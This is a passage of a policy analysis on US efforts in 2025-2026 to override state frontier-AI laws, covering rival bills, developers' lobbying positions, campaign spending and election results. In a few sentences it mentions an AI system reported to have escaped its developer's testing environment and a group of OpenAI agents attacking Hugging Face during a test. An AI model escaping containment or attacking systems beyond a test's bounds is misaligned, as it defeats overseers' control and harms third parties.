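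A duty of care would restore something like the central idea of SB 1047, which California's governor had rejected two years earlier. It would also cover risks that no regulator had thought to write rules for. Its effect would depend on who could enforce it. The negotiators had not published a text and were still arguing over who should run the safety tests. Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, wanted developers to test their models with government experts. The Republican negotiators were Cruz and John Thune, the Senate majority leader. Cruz had canceled a committee vote planned for before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

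Senator Maria Cantwell, who had helped write the 2024 privacy bill, had her own frontier AI framework by early October. In November, House plans offered the clearest alternative to a federal ceiling, because they would keep stronger state laws. Such a federal floor would remove Carson's main objection to the June draft, but it would also leave developers exposed to the future state rules that supporters of preemption worry about.

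The table compares the original moratorium with the three later proposals whose main terms are known.

| | 2025 moratorium | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on developers | None | Safety frameworks, incident reports and outside verification | Similar duties, in three tiers | Duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks |
| Enforcing agency | None | Commerce Department, with federal and state attorneys general | Commerce Department, with federal and state attorneys general | Under negotiation |
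| Power to block a model | None | None | Yes, if the catastrophic risk is imminent | Yes, for certain models judged unsafe |
| Power to update standards | None | Commerce can write rules | Commerce sets minimum requirements for frameworks and reviews them yearly | Not published |
| State laws displaced | Most laws that regulate AI | Laws that specifically regulate model development | Laws on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | State AI laws, to an extent not yet published |
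| State laws saved | Laws that help AI to spread | General laws, common-law claims and laws on use | General laws and laws on use, child safety and state purchasing | Not published |
| Duration | Ten years | Three years | No expiry date | Not published |

In little more than a year, proposals to override state AI laws went from imposing no federal duties to including a power to stop dangerous models. The states contributed more to this change than the executive order did, because they kept passing laws while Congress refused to override those laws without setting federal rules in their place. Events also played a part; when the FRONTIER Act was introduced, Erin Houchin of Indiana, one of its Republican sponsors, cited an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

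### After the November 2026 elections

None of these proposals has become law. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to committees including Energy and Commerce, and it remained in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Like the privacy bills, it will expire if it has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in a Congress with Democrats in control of both chambers.

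Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork to outlast the elections but think the elections could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) also judges strong federal legislation much more likely than before, but notes that it would still need President Trump's signature. That gives both sides a reason to bargain, since Trump wants state laws overridden and the new majority can refuse unless the federal replacement is strict enough. But Democrats disagree about what terms to accept. Trahan and two other Democrats sponsored a bill with a permanent ceiling, while critics such as Carson, a former Democratic congressman, objected even to one that lasted three years.

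Delay also changes the bargain, because the New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of January, around the time the new Congress meets. Developers will then have to comply with three state frontier laws instead of one, and members of Congress from those states will be voting on whether to override rules already in force.

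## What the developers have asked for

Developers have asked for a federal rule to replace state AI laws, and also for those laws to be overridden without a replacement. Congress has twice refused to override them without a replacement. A company that asks for a federal rule offers to take on duties that a government can enforce, while one that asks only for relief from state laws offers nothing binding in return. The table sorts the main requests by whether they include a federal rule.

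| Date | Company | Federal duties it proposed | Relief from state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | OpenAI | A license for the most capable models | Not requested |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | None, only a voluntary partnership | Requested |
| March 2025 | Google | A national framework for frontier models, with few details | Requested |
| June 2025 | Anthropic | Publishing safety policies and testing plans | Acceptable once a federal standard existed |
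| December 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz | Publishing basic facts about each model | Requested for laws on model development |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Outside testing, and a government power to block models | Acceptable only if the federal law was "rigorous" |
| September 2026 | Anthropic (draft bill) | Outside evaluation, incident reports and court orders to block models | Included for those subjects |
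| November 2026 | Anthropic | Five requirements, including limits on the speed of AI development | Limited, since federal law would mainly be a floor |

### OpenAI: licensing, then relief, then rules again

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for federal regulation before any state had a frontier AI law. Testifying to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in May 2023, he proposed a new agency that would issue and revoke licenses for models above some level of capability. The agency would set safety standards, such as tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and independent auditors would check that developers met them. He wanted to exempt smaller companies and open-source projects whose models fell below the threshold.

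A licensing agency would have had more power than any state law or federal bill since. Even SB 1047 would have let developers decide whether a model was safe enough to release.

Critics suspected that OpenAI wanted licensing in order to keep competitors out. The exemption for small developers partly addresses this concern, but a small company would have needed a license once it caught up with OpenAI. OpenAI was also less enthusiastic about regulation in Europe. *Time* reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied officials there not to treat general-purpose models like its own as high-risk under the EU's AI Act.

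OpenAI opposed California's bill SB 1047. In an August 2024 letter, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that the letter did not criticize a single provision, and that companies could not avoid the law by leaving because it would apply to anyone doing business in the state.

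In its March 2025 submission to the White House on a national AI plan, OpenAI asked for relief from state laws without a binding federal rule to replace them. In exchange, developers would share what they knew with the federal government through a voluntary partnership. The company counted 781 AI bills that state legislators had already introduced that year. It had a reasonable case for federal testing, because the officials who know most about biological weapons and foreign hackers work for the federal government and have access to secret intelligence. That supports creating a federal program, but it isn't a reason to remove state duties while the program stays optional.

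Altman went further in May 2025, when he told a Senate committee that complying with 50 different sets of rules would be very difficult and asked for a single federal framework with a "light touch". He also said that requiring government approval before the release of a model would be "disastrous" for American leadership. Two years earlier he had proposed an agency that could refuse a license. He may have sincerely changed his mind, since Chinese developers had nearly caught up by then. The political incentives had also changed, because the new president opposed AI regulation and there were far more state bills.

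In August 2025 OpenAI suggested a compromise to Governor Newsom of California, under which the state could treat a developer as meeting its rules if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice for AI. A company could then satisfy several governments with one set of documents. Californians would lose protection if the agreement was less demanding than the state's own law, as a voluntary one might be.

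By September 2026 OpenAI was asking for mandatory federal rules. It had also asked California to toughen a law it once fought, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called the industry's turn to state lawmaking "reverse federalism", while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund campaign groups that want Congress to override the states. Stan thinks these positions are consistent if OpenAI's aim is to influence who writes the rules. That is plausible, but almost any company that lobbies could be said to have that aim. The request to toughen a state law is better evidence of what OpenAI would accept, because the company would have to obey the tougher law.

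On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want developers to agree on a series of these limits and to pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

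They suggest using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives the correct next word a typical probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. An agreement might forbid developers to go below 7 until they had shown that their safeguards worked. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but later training can make a model much better at hacking or planning without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

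The proposal asks developers to restrain themselves together. It requests neither a federal rule nor relief, but it may still need a federal law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warns that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support, presumably because competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law. Developers therefore have a reason to want Congress involved that is unrelated to overriding the states.

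### Anthropic before the leak

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, testified to the same Senate subcommittee two months after Altman. He asked for a system of testing and auditing for new, more powerful models, but he thought the science of measuring their dangers still needed a lot of work.

The first state bill to test Anthropic's position was California's SB 1047, which the company said in July 2024 it would support only if legislators changed it. Anthropic wanted the state to hold developers responsible when poor precautions led to a catastrophe, instead of enforcing safety standards before anything had gone wrong. It also opposed creating a new state agency for frontier models. Legislators made several of the changes Anthropic wanted, which weakened the bill. Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. This was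 more favorable than OpenAI's response but well short of an endorsement.

Anthropic opposed the ten-year moratorium. In a *New York Times* essay in June 2025, Amodei called it too blunt and proposed that Congress require developers to publish how they test for serious risks and what they do about them. He accepted that such a standard could supersede state laws. No state had a frontier law in force, so a federal duty to publish would have been an improvement. It would also have been a small concession in exchange for preemption, because Anthropic already published much of this information and preemption would have prevented states from later requiring audits, as Illinois now does.

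The company endorsed SB 53 that September, saying that it preferred federal rules but that AI was advancing too quickly to wait for Congress to act. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic also helped pass the New York and Illinois laws. He says the company had concentrated on transparency until then because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the risks would take. Detailed rules, he argues, might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers, whereas disclosure would produce the evidence for better rules later.

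By June 2026 Amodei thought the evidence had arrived. He cited Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability had alarmed banks and governments. Along with the essay, Anthropic published the Advanced AI Framework, a legislative proposal modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. It would require qualified outsiders to test powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks, subject to protections against political favoritism. Developers would also have to secure their models against theft and report serious incidents promptly.

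On June 10, Anthropic told Congress not to block state AI rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law addressing catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). This was much more than the company had asked for in return for preemption a year earlier. But "rigorous" is vague, and nobody outside the company could tell what it would accept until its own bill appeared.

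### What the leaked draft would have done

Politico published that bill on October 16, 2026. Anthropic had given it to a small number of congressional offices as a discussion draft. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the last edits dated from September 29 and that the bill used thresholds of 10²⁵ operations and $500 million in revenue. The revenue threshold matches the one in the state laws, but the computing threshold is a tenth of theirs. If a developer had to meet both tests, the lower computing threshold would probably have added few companies, because most firms that have that much revenue and train their own models already exceed the state computing threshold.

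The draft set a high bar for stopping a model. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the risk had to be foreseeable and imminent and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

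Even then, the Commerce Department would have had to petition a federal court, make its own detailed case and persuade a judge to issue a 45-day order. No other federal agency or official could have suspended a model.

Suppose an outside evaluator discovered that a model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. The evaluator would have 72 hours to warn the Commerce Department, which would then have to petition a court and win before the developer had to stop. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could order the developer to stop before hearing its objections.

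The draft would have displaced state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including the main parts of the California, New York and Illinois frontier AI laws. It would have preserved state laws on child safety and civil rights, whistleblower protections, and common-law lawsuits.

Several of these terms were weaker than what Anthropic had proposed in public that June.

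| | June 2026 proposal | Draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate models | A government agency, or private bodies that the government authorizes and inspects | Evaluators that register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Standards for evaluators | Yes | None, and Commerce could not add any |
| Grounds for blocking a model | Unacceptable risk in any of four areas | Imminent risk of mass harm from one of three causes |
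| Who decides | The government, in light of outside tests | A federal court |

The analogy with aviation also failed. Regulators must certify a new type of aircraft before an airline can carry passengers in it, but under the draft a developer could release a model unless the government stopped it in court.

### The criticism

In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which would require the government to license verifiers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that without licenses, auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The draft let developers pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. That would stop a developer from buying a favorable result outright, but an evaluator that was too strict could still lose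 the next contract.

Weak evaluators would also have made it harder to stop a dangerous model. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. If the evaluator missed a danger, Commerce would have little evidence to take to court.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and objected to its instructions to judges. It required them to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public, but not how leaving the model in use might harm the public. Judges tend to take such lists seriously, and this one included only reasons to refuse an order, though a judge would presumably consider the model's dangers anyway, since the whole petition would be about them. The court also had to decide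 every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, although few judges know much about AI.

Calvin also objected to the draft's limits on the states, which would have prevented their legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act has no such limits. Calvin concluded that the draft "likely makes it harder than under existing law" for a court to restrict a frontier model. If he is right, on this point Anthropic was asking to replace state power with a weaker federal power.

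Hashim also criticized the draft for being rigid. Commerce could never have set standards for evaluators or defined what counted as a safe model, so only Congress could have tightened the rules. This is an extreme case of Buzbee's objection to ceilings, because neither the states nor a federal agency could have corrected a mistake. Such rigidity was an odd choice for a company whose co-founder, Jack Clark, had recently said that AI might be able to improve itself without human help as early as 2027.

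Besides the criticism that the draft was weak, some social media users asked whether Anthropic's approach would put open-source competitors at a disadvantage. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, has argued that safeguards for advanced systems could burden small companies and independent developers more heavily. The draft's revenue test partly addressed that concern. Hashim also praised the draft's provisions on company security and said it addressed the risks of containment failures and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act did.

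### The case for the draft, and Anthropic's reply

Anthropic had better reasons than most companies to want a judge to check the government's power over it. It had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. An official who could halt a model by signing an order could punish a company for such a refusal. Mowshowitz took this as evidence that Anthropic was more afraid of what the government might do to it than of a government unable to restrain every developer. Both fears are reasonable, and a power to stop dangerous models will be safer if officials cannot easily abuse it.

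Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to the critics over the following days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his reply at length. Cimino said the company had been promoting its framework for months and that policymakers wanted to see it as a bill. He argued that courts should apply a meaningful standard before halting a model, but agreed that the bar must not be so high that the government could never use the power. He compared the process to how officials handle urgent workplace or chemical dangers.

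Mowshowitz rejected the comparison because mistakes with frontier AI could be impossible to undo. He noted that even the workplace safety law can work quickly, since the government can get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. He would let the government take a model down immediately and argue about it afterwards. He thought the government already does this informally and badly, as its handling of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 showed, so a formal power with a quick appeal would be an improvement. An emergency order that a judge had to review within a few days might satisfy both sides, since it would stop the model quickly without leaving the decision to one official for long.

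Cimino said that Anthropic had taken the harm thresholds directly from California law. That is true, but SB 53 uses the figures of 50 people and $1 billion to determine which risks a developer has to assess and write about, while the draft used them to determine which models the government could stop. Under the draft, a model that seemed certain to cause $800 million in damage would have stayed on the market unless the developer withdrew it voluntarily or the government could use some other power.

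An attack in July 2026 shows how the conditions might have worked. During a cybersecurity test, a large group of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei wrote in September that the attack did minimal economic damage, but that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could be capable of taking over the entire internet and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The actual damage would have been far below the draft's threshold. Commerce could have relied on the possible future damage instead, but a judge might not have considered a danger 6 to 12 months away imminent. Cimino acknowledged that it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds.

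Cimino defended preemption by pointing to federal laws on nuclear power and high-risk medical devices, which also override state rules. The comparison helps Anthropic in one way, because the draft preserved the kind of lawsuit that the device law bars. But it also hurts Anthropic, because the federal government has to approve reactors and high-risk devices before companies can operate or sell them. If overriding the states requires that level of federal protection, the draft did not provide it.

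He also gave a political reason for including preemption, saying that some members of Congress were very reluctant to pass a bill that did not limit regulation at either the state or the federal level. A strict bill would protect nobody if it could not pass. Mowshowitz answered that a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it wants, and that negotiators will treat the text as a starting point. Anthropic had begun with terms he would have found unacceptable even as a compromise.

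Cimino promised to rewrite the preemption section to make clear that states could set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down. He still thought national standards made sense for incident reports and the public disclosure of testing.

### Amodei's revised position

In November, Amodei (2026) published a new set of principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, saying that federal law should have at least five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the company with the same access as employees, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the frontier of AI as a whole. Anthropic had already committed to embedded evaluators and begun working with some.

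In passages of the essay quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wrote that a federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also wrote that obeying federal law should not protect a company from liability if it failed to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz, who had been among the harshest critics of the draft, strongly agreed on both points.

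This is a large change from June 2025, when Amodei would have let a national transparency standard supersede state laws. The cause is hard to identify because the draft had embarrassed the company, AI had become more dangerous, and Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, which made a stricter bill more realistic. The words "primarily" and "most" allow some exceptions. If Anthropic still wants uniform national rules on disclosure and incident reports, as Cimino suggested in October, Congress could follow its advice and still override much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

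On December 7 Amodei discussed the draft. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that he had not read it. He said some congressional offices had asked for language reflecting Anthropic's approach. He also said his team had gone beyond its task by turning the ideas into a complete document, and had made the preemption language too broad. He said the company's position on regulation had not changed, and that he would personally join its lobbying in Washington and the states.

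His account makes it less likely that Anthropic's leadership meant the draft to weaken regulation. It is not entirely reassuring, because Anthropic's negotiators with Congress wrote terms that their chief executive later called too broad, and he corrected them only after the text leaked. The next version Anthropic gives Congress will be better evidence of its position than the draft or the apology.

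### Google, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Andreessen Horowitz

Google has wanted preemption in exchange for fairly light federal rules. In 2023 it told the Commerce Department that existing agencies should regulate AI in their own fields, with technical help from a central body, instead of a new "Department of AI". In its March 2025 submission to the White House, it asked for federal preemption of state laws that affect frontier models, along with a national framework focused on security. Google also argued that a developer should not be responsible for how customers use a model when it cannot see or control that use. This argument is fair for many ordinary products built on a model, but less convincing for dangers that the developer could have found by testing the model before release.

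Google and OpenAI have also disagreed with Anthropic over a Massachusetts Senate proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months, as The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports. The proposal resembles Anthropic's June 2026 request to Congress for outside testing.

In May 2023 Microsoft made one of the most demanding proposals, that a new federal agency license the most capable models and the data centers that run them. That September its president, Brad Smith, praised a Senate plan for a licensing body. Microsoft could have met such rules more easily than most rivals, since it already owned large, secure data centers.

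Microsoft also seems to have been willing to accept a moratorium on state AI laws without national rules to replace them. The *Financial Times* reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium. Around the same time, Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, publicly criticized the proposal, arguing that well-designed regulation can help a field advance.

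Meta's main concern has been who is responsible for open models, which anyone can download and modify. It opposed SB 1047 because it thought the bill would make developers liable for changes other people made to their models, and that companies would then stop releasing them openly. When California passed SB 53, which relies on disclosure instead, Meta called the law a positive step toward balanced regulation. Meta would therefore probably tolerate a national version of SB 53, but would be much less likely to accept a federal duty of care like the one in the Senate draft.

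xAI has the least consistent record. Its founder, Elon Musk, said in August 2024 that California should probably pass SB 1047, which made him the most prominent leader of an AI company to support the bill. Since then xAI has sued Colorado, and it has sued California over the law that requires developers to summarize their training data. A successful lawsuit of this kind removes a state rule without replacing it. Musk's support for SB 1047 suggests that he would accept strict rules against catastrophe while rejecting rules about data and discrimination. That position is coherent, but xAI has not offered Congress a detailed bargain.

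Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, including many startups, published a plan for federal legislation in December 2025. Under the plan, Congress would bar states from regulating how companies develop models but let states punish harmful uses. In exchange, developers would publish basic facts about each model, such as who built it and what it is for, which would take them little time. The government would also do more to protect children and guard against serious security threats.

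The firm argues that startups cannot afford to follow fifty different laws. This is a strong argument against a broad law like Colorado's original AI Act, which applied to companies of many sizes, but a weak one against the state frontier laws, because their main duties fall only on large developers.

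## How the companies press their case: money, lobbyists and the states

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying the federal government in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60% more than a year earlier. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts their total since the start of 2024 at about $37 million, roughly half of it spent in 2026. Nvidia has its own concerns, such as limits on chip exports to China, so the total overstates what frontier developers spent on AI rules.

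The older technology companies still spend more on lobbying than Anthropic and OpenAI. In the first half of 2026, Google spent around $6.5 million and Microsoft around $5 million, about the same as in earlier years, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a *Financial Times* report. Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million. Anthropic's six-month total exceeded the $3.1 million it reported for all of 2025 (Quartz, 2026). Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, the most of any big technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

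Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day* (2026) counted 324 lobbyists working for six technology and AI companies in the second quarter, or about three for every five members of Congress.

### What lobbying reports leave out

Hillier's *Feeling the Elephant* explains that the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires companies to file public reports naming their lobbyists and the topics they discussed. Companies do not have to disclose how much they spent on each topic, which members of Congress they met or what they asked for. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter lobbying on export controls, cybersecurity, AI safety standards and other issues, but its filing does not show how much of that concerned preemption. Two companies can also list the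 same bill while wanting opposite things.

Any total for AI lobbying is rough. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) estimated that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. Some of the growth may come from technology lobbyists relabeling their work. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology lobbying group whose partners include OpenAI, said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts* that anyone who used to lobby on technology has "probably rebranded" as an AI lobbyist.

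The federal reports also omit lobbying in state capitals, donations to campaign groups and most advertising. In May 2026, The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) drew attention to a *WIRED* investigation of Build American AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for the industry. It found that the group's vendors had sought left-leaning influencers to promote its message on TikTok and Instagram without disclosing who was paying.

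### Two rival networks

Far more money has gone into elections. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It must disclose its donors, but many super PACs work alongside nonprofits that can usually keep their own donors secret.

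Leading the Future, the largest network, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and planned to support friendly candidates in both parties (Fortune (2025)). It wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its model was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to punish candidates who favored strict rules and reward those who did not. By April 2026, Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)).

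Public First, which started a few months later to oppose it, wants stronger safeguards and opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes stronger ones. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, works with one Democratic and one Republican super PAC, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). Brad Carson, who called the preemption in the June draft a generational mistake, heads the nonprofit. It said it had raised over $80 million by the end of June (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). So Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, was exaggerating when he told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

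### Whose money it is

News reports often describe one network as OpenAI's and the other as Anthropic's. The main reported donations are more mixed.

| Donor | Whose money | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Investors' own | Leading the Future | $25 million each |
| Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | An executive's household | Leading the Future | $12.5 million each by April 2026 |
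| Anthropic | The company's | Public First Action | $40 million |
| Dario Amodei | An executive's own | Public First | $1 million |
| Meta | The company's | Its own super PACs | "Tens of millions" pledged |

Sludge's *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (2026) lists the Brockmans' gifts, which came from them and not from OpenAI. The distinction matters because their network wants light regulation, while by September 2026 OpenAI was asking for mandatory federal rules. But Brockman is OpenAI's president, so members of Congress may reasonably assume that he and the company want similar things.

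When Anthropic (2026) announced its second $20 million gift in July, it said neither gift could be used to influence an election. When it announced the first gift in February, Anthropic (2026) described support for public education and policy work but did not mention this limit. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) presented that first gift as help for a group that was backing candidates. Even with the limit, the gifts can help candidates indirectly, because a group that uses Anthropic's money for its educational work can spend more of its other donors' money on candidates.

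Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in political giving by AI companies, executives and investors before the midterms. The total shows the scale of giving but combines donors who disagree about regulation. In May, the center, which wants tighter limits on political money, filed a complaint with the Federal Election Commission. It alleges that two super PACs in the Leading the Future network, American Mission and Think Big, used shell companies to hide how they spent their money (Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026)).

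### The race in New York and the November results

The two networks fought hardest over one House seat. Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for the 12th District, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) uses federal records and gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, over two-fifths of what the networks spent on all primaries. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future kept an opponent out of Congress but did not gain an ally.

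The networks became more cautious after that. Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told him the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centers and AI that threatened their jobs. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

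Its largest spending on a competitive race was in South Carolina, where two linked super PACs backed the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Stan puts the spending at $4.8 million, and White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts it at nearly $4.1 million. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". In North Carolina, Leading the Future spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout win a Republican primary, but she lost in November.

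Public First did somewhat better, though not consistently. It spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican who lost his seat, but it also spent $960,000 in a primary on an Alabama Republican who lost in November. Most Republicans whom either side supported in close races lost, probably more because Democrats had a very good year than because of anything the networks did. Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, which are better evidence of what voters thought about AI than the candidate races are.

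A high win rate would not have proved much either, because a group can give small sums to dozens of candidates who are going to win anyway and then advertise its record. Fairshake's spokesman said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The same caution applies to Sludge's April report that AI industry groups were winning nearly all their primaries. Donations to safe candidates may still earn goodwill from people who will vote on AI bills, but election results cannot measure that.

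Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million left.

### "Reverse federalism"

OpenAI's Chris Lehane calls the strategy of getting states to adopt similar laws that together act as a national standard "reverse federalism." Companies often follow a large state's rules nationwide, which is known as the California effect, so a few matching laws in large states can achieve much of what a federal law would. The technology industry earlier spread model privacy statutes in much the same way.

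The strategy has partly succeeded. The New York and Illinois laws have much in common with California's, though both are stricter in places. Similar state laws can give a company uniform rules for a while, but only Congress can guarantee that no state will pass a stricter one.

This helps explain why OpenAI asked California to toughen a law the company once fought. If California matched stricter requirements elsewhere, OpenAI could follow one set of rules, and other states would have a strict law to copy instead of writing their own. The company may also think the risks have grown, or that it could meet a tougher law more easily than its rivals. OpenAI could have all of these motives, and the request alone is not enough to tell which ones it has.

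Working in the states also gives OpenAI a fallback, because similar state laws keep its costs down if Congress does nothing. If Congress does act, it can copy a text that several states have already accepted. But the strategy weakens the industry's argument that state laws form a patchwork, because it makes those laws more alike.

Meta has put company money into state politics, pledging tens of millions of dollars to new super PACs, including one called Meta California (Issue One, 2025).

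### The trip to Austin

The ITI Institute paid for a dozen congressional aides to spend three days in Austin, Texas, in late May 2026. Its parent, the Information Technology Industry Council, is a trade association that lobbies for federal preemption. Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, reports that the aides toured facilities, attended dinners and heard briefings from executives of Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies.

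The congressional staff on the trip included senior lawyers for the House subcommittee that oversees AI and an aide to Tom Emmer, the third-ranking House Republican. The legislative directors for Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee, who help lead the House Democrats' AI task force, also went. House rules generally let a group that employs lobbyists pay only for one-day trips, while groups without lobbyists can pay for longer ones. That may be why the institute, rather than its parent, sponsored the visit.

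Four days after the aides got back, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released their June draft, which would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. The trade association's chief executive, Jason Oxman, said the group looked forward to working with Congress "to advance preemptive federal AI legislation". J.B. Branch of Public Citizen said the draft "strips states of their authority" to respond to harms.

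The timing is weak evidence that the trip shaped the draft, though it looks bad. A 269-page bill takes more than four days to write, so most of the text must have existed before the aides left. The trip more likely affected what happened after the draft, since these aides advise the people who decide whether a bill advances and how to amend it. Three days with Google and Nvidia could teach them a lot about how the technology works. It would also leave them more familiar with the companies' objections than with those of a state attorney general or a safety group, unless someone paid for a similar trip to hear from them.

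### What the spending has bought

The industry's spending has won it little in Congress so far. Both attempts to override state laws without a federal replacement failed, even though the industry had access to the White House. Transformer reports that President Trump endorsed the second attempt shortly after a White House visit by Nathan Leamer, who runs an organization financed by Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman. Transformer argued that the failure had made Trump look weak and would make him wary of taking such advice again.

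Those defeats are weaker evidence about campaign spending, because Leading the Future did not exist when the Senate rejected the moratorium in July 2025 and had barely begun to spend when the second attempt collapsed that December. A fairer test is whether legislators grew more timid after seeing Bores lose, and there is little sign that they did. The FRONTIER Act came out a month after his defeat with sponsors from both parties, and unlike the June draft, it gave the government the power to stop dangerous models. But some members may have decided not to sponsor anything, and there would be no record of that.

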